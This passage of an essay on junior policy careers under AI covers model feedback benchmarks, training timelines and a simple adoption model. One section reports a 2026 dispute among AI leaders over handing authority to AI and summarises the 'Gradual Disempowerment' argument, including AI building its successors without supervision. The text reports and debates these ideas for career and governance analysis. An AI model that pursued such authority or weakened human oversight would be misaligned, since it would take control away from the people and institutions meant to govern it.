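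*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI models on policy work itself. When an American agency proposes a regulation, it invites public comments and must respond to the significant ones. The researchers collected 42.3 million of these comments from 44 agencies, then asked AI models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched anything real commenters had said. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with fewer citations and less evidence, and without arguments from personal experience. Most leaned towards the government's views, agreeing with up to 68% of the claims made by government commenters but as little as 26% of those made by labour unions. Asking a model to adopt a persona did not fix this.

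The 18 to 30% shows what an office would miss if it asked a model for feedback instead of asking the public. It doesn't measure quality, since a point that no commenter raised may still be a good one. Agencies do use public comments. They took wording directly from about 11% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to changed provisions, and from 26% of those matched to added provisions. For now, a junior who visits a warehouse and comes back with an objection that nobody at the agency had thought of supplies something the models don't.

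The best score on Harvey's benchmark more than tripled in five months, so funders shouldn't count on this gap lasting until 2035. When they hire juniors for the 2030s, they should assume that AI will be able to do most of the analysis by then, and ask what else the juniors could contribute.

### Less practice, or faster promotion

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. A junior who starts in January 2027 would have less than a year's experience when that period begins and less than four years' when it ends. The interviewees expected more demand for strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. In governance, the report's author saw demand for people who can take a general idea and get a government to act on it. MATS had not formally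 checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had turned out to be.

AI could slow the training of junior policy staff by doing the tasks they learn from, such as summarising hearings, comparing versions of a bill and writing memos that someone more experienced corrects. Software teams already have a version of this problem. Senior engineers learned to recognise bad code by writing code themselves, so they notice when AI has designed something badly and tell it what to fix. Juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all.

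AI could also speed up a junior hire's training. If it writes the summaries, she can spend her first year attending meetings she would otherwise only have read about. It can criticise her drafts before they reach her supervisor, which would help a field that is short of mentors. She might then negotiate the text of a standard in her second year instead of her fourth.

In the earlier model, a junior who needs eight years of training has a 38% chance of being ready in time, assuming Kokotajlo's November forecast and a decision window that stays open for four years after AI arrives. If AI cuts her training to six years, the chance rises to 50%. If the lost practice stretches it to ten, the chance falls to 26%.

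Which of these happens depends partly on her employer. A think tank could have her write her own answer before she sees the AI's, and then work out why the two differ. That takes longer than sending the AI's answer straight to the client, and an office with a deadline will be tempted to skip it. Some of her training also can't go faster. An official who has worked with her through two budget rounds will trust her more than one who met her last month, however good her software is.

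In the market for legal services, lower-priced firms loosely resemble the junior with AI, and the largest firms resemble the expensive senior. American law firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly, and demand for lower-priced firms grew faster in 2025. But the largest firms' revenue rose by 13% with almost no increase in hours billed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients may move routine work to cheaper firms and keep paying more for the judgement, reputation and relationships of the expensive ones. Much of this shift began before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects. If policy work followed the same pattern, though, a junior with good tools would take over some of a senior's analysis, while the senior's contacts would become more valuable.

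### Advice and authority

Besides good analysis, a government needs someone with the legal power to sign a rule, someone to answer for it when it goes wrong, and someone to persuade the people it affects to accept it. Institutions now give these jobs to people. American courts have overturned rules because an agency failed to explain its reasons. AI could draft the explanation, but officials would still have to adopt and defend it. Even at OpenAI, where agents do much of the research, people decide whether to scale up a project, pause it or release the result.

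This protects ministers better than it protects their staff. A minister who can get excellent advice from AI within a minute might keep all her power but only half of her advisers. The advisers most likely to stay are those who hold some of that power, such as the right to agree to a clause on her behalf, and those who hear things from other people that a machine wouldn't be told. She may also want someone who has checked the AI's reasoning and will lose their job if it is wrong.

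Zhang and colleagues have a simple model of when a client lets its lawyers use AI, and it fits government quite well. Using AI on a matter brings a fixed benefit, *b*. It also brings an expected loss that grows with the value at stake, *v*, at a rate *ρ* that reflects worries about errors and confidentiality. The client allows AI if:

*b* ≥ *ρ* × *v*, or equivalently *v* ≤ *b* ÷ *ρ*

Suppose AI saves $10,000 of work and the client expects to lose 1% of the value at stake by using it. The client will then allow AI on matters worth up to $1 million. If the expected loss falls to 0.1%, the limit rises to $10 million.

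So people keep the biggest decisions longest, which helps a junior who has reached a senior post by then but hurts a beginner, because supervisors let beginners practise on small matters, where AI takes over soonest. The model may also leave out a political factor, since a voter who objects to a machine deciding who gets a disability benefit may object just as strongly when the machine is nearly always right.

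### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should keep. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical.

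The article linked the view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to hand decisions to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

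Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks people may need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that helps build its successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its story.

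Leaders of rival companies had already publicly supported human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as everyone else.

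Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many more people expect a handover to AI than support one. He said in a lecture that the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people believe this is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject that belief, according to a 2026 article in The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball also predicts that officials will make much of AI policy during overlapping emergencies. An official handling several emergencies at once might value a trained junior, but she might also let AI decide because no person is quick enough.

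Amodei, Altman, Wang and Ball all say that people should remain in charge of society, but that is less reassuring for a policy adviser than for a politician. Comparing five options for a chip export rule and recommending one is a task, in Amodei's sense, and AI could do the whole of it while an elected government kept all its authority.

Public promises may also give way to competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people's interests largely because they needed people's work. Once AI does the work better, it argues, leaders at every level will be under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. The argument seems stronger for companies than for governments, since a slow ministry doesn't go bankrupt. Politicians also have to consider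 voters. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." But a defence ministry that waits for human approval may face as much pressure as any company if its enemy doesn't wait.

### Which junior jobs keep their value

Nobody knows yet how much of policy staff's work AI will be able to do, but a funder can ask which junior jobs would still be worth having under each possible outcome.

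| What happens | Junior jobs that keep their value | Junior jobs that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the analysis but still makes errors that only specialists notice | Testing AI systems, drafting technical standards, explaining test results to officials | Summaries and routine first drafts |
| AI does nearly all the analysis and people keep the authority | Posts in ministries and legislatures, negotiation, inspection, work with unions and companies | Most desk research, including much of what think tanks publish |
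| People hand major decisions to AI | Work before the handover on what AI may decide and who can reverse it, and any oversight posts that remain afterwards | Careers meant to reach their peak after the handover |

In the middle case, a junior's first job matters more than the quality of her research. A year in a legislator's office gives her contacts and perhaps some delegated authority, while a year of writing papers mostly improves a skill that AI will soon supply. Experienced officials would still have better contacts than she does, so her advantage would be in relationships that are only now forming, such as those between a new AI regulator and the companies it inspects.

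A handover to AI would end the decision window for human staff, even if important choices still arose for decades. If governments hand over the main decisions two years after transformative AI arrives instead of four, the junior's 38% chance of being ready in time falls to 26%. The rules for the handover would also have to be written before it happens, which favours people who already have influence. The junior could still help write them as a specialist, for example by working out how a court could suspend an AI system's decision while it hears an appeal.

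The jobs in the first two rows overlap more than they seem to. Someone who tests AI models at a government institute and regularly explains the results to ministers learns to catch AI's errors and becomes known to officials. If AI later does the testing without her, she will still have the job of explaining the results. A fellow who spends the same years working alone on a research project will have a harder time finding other work.
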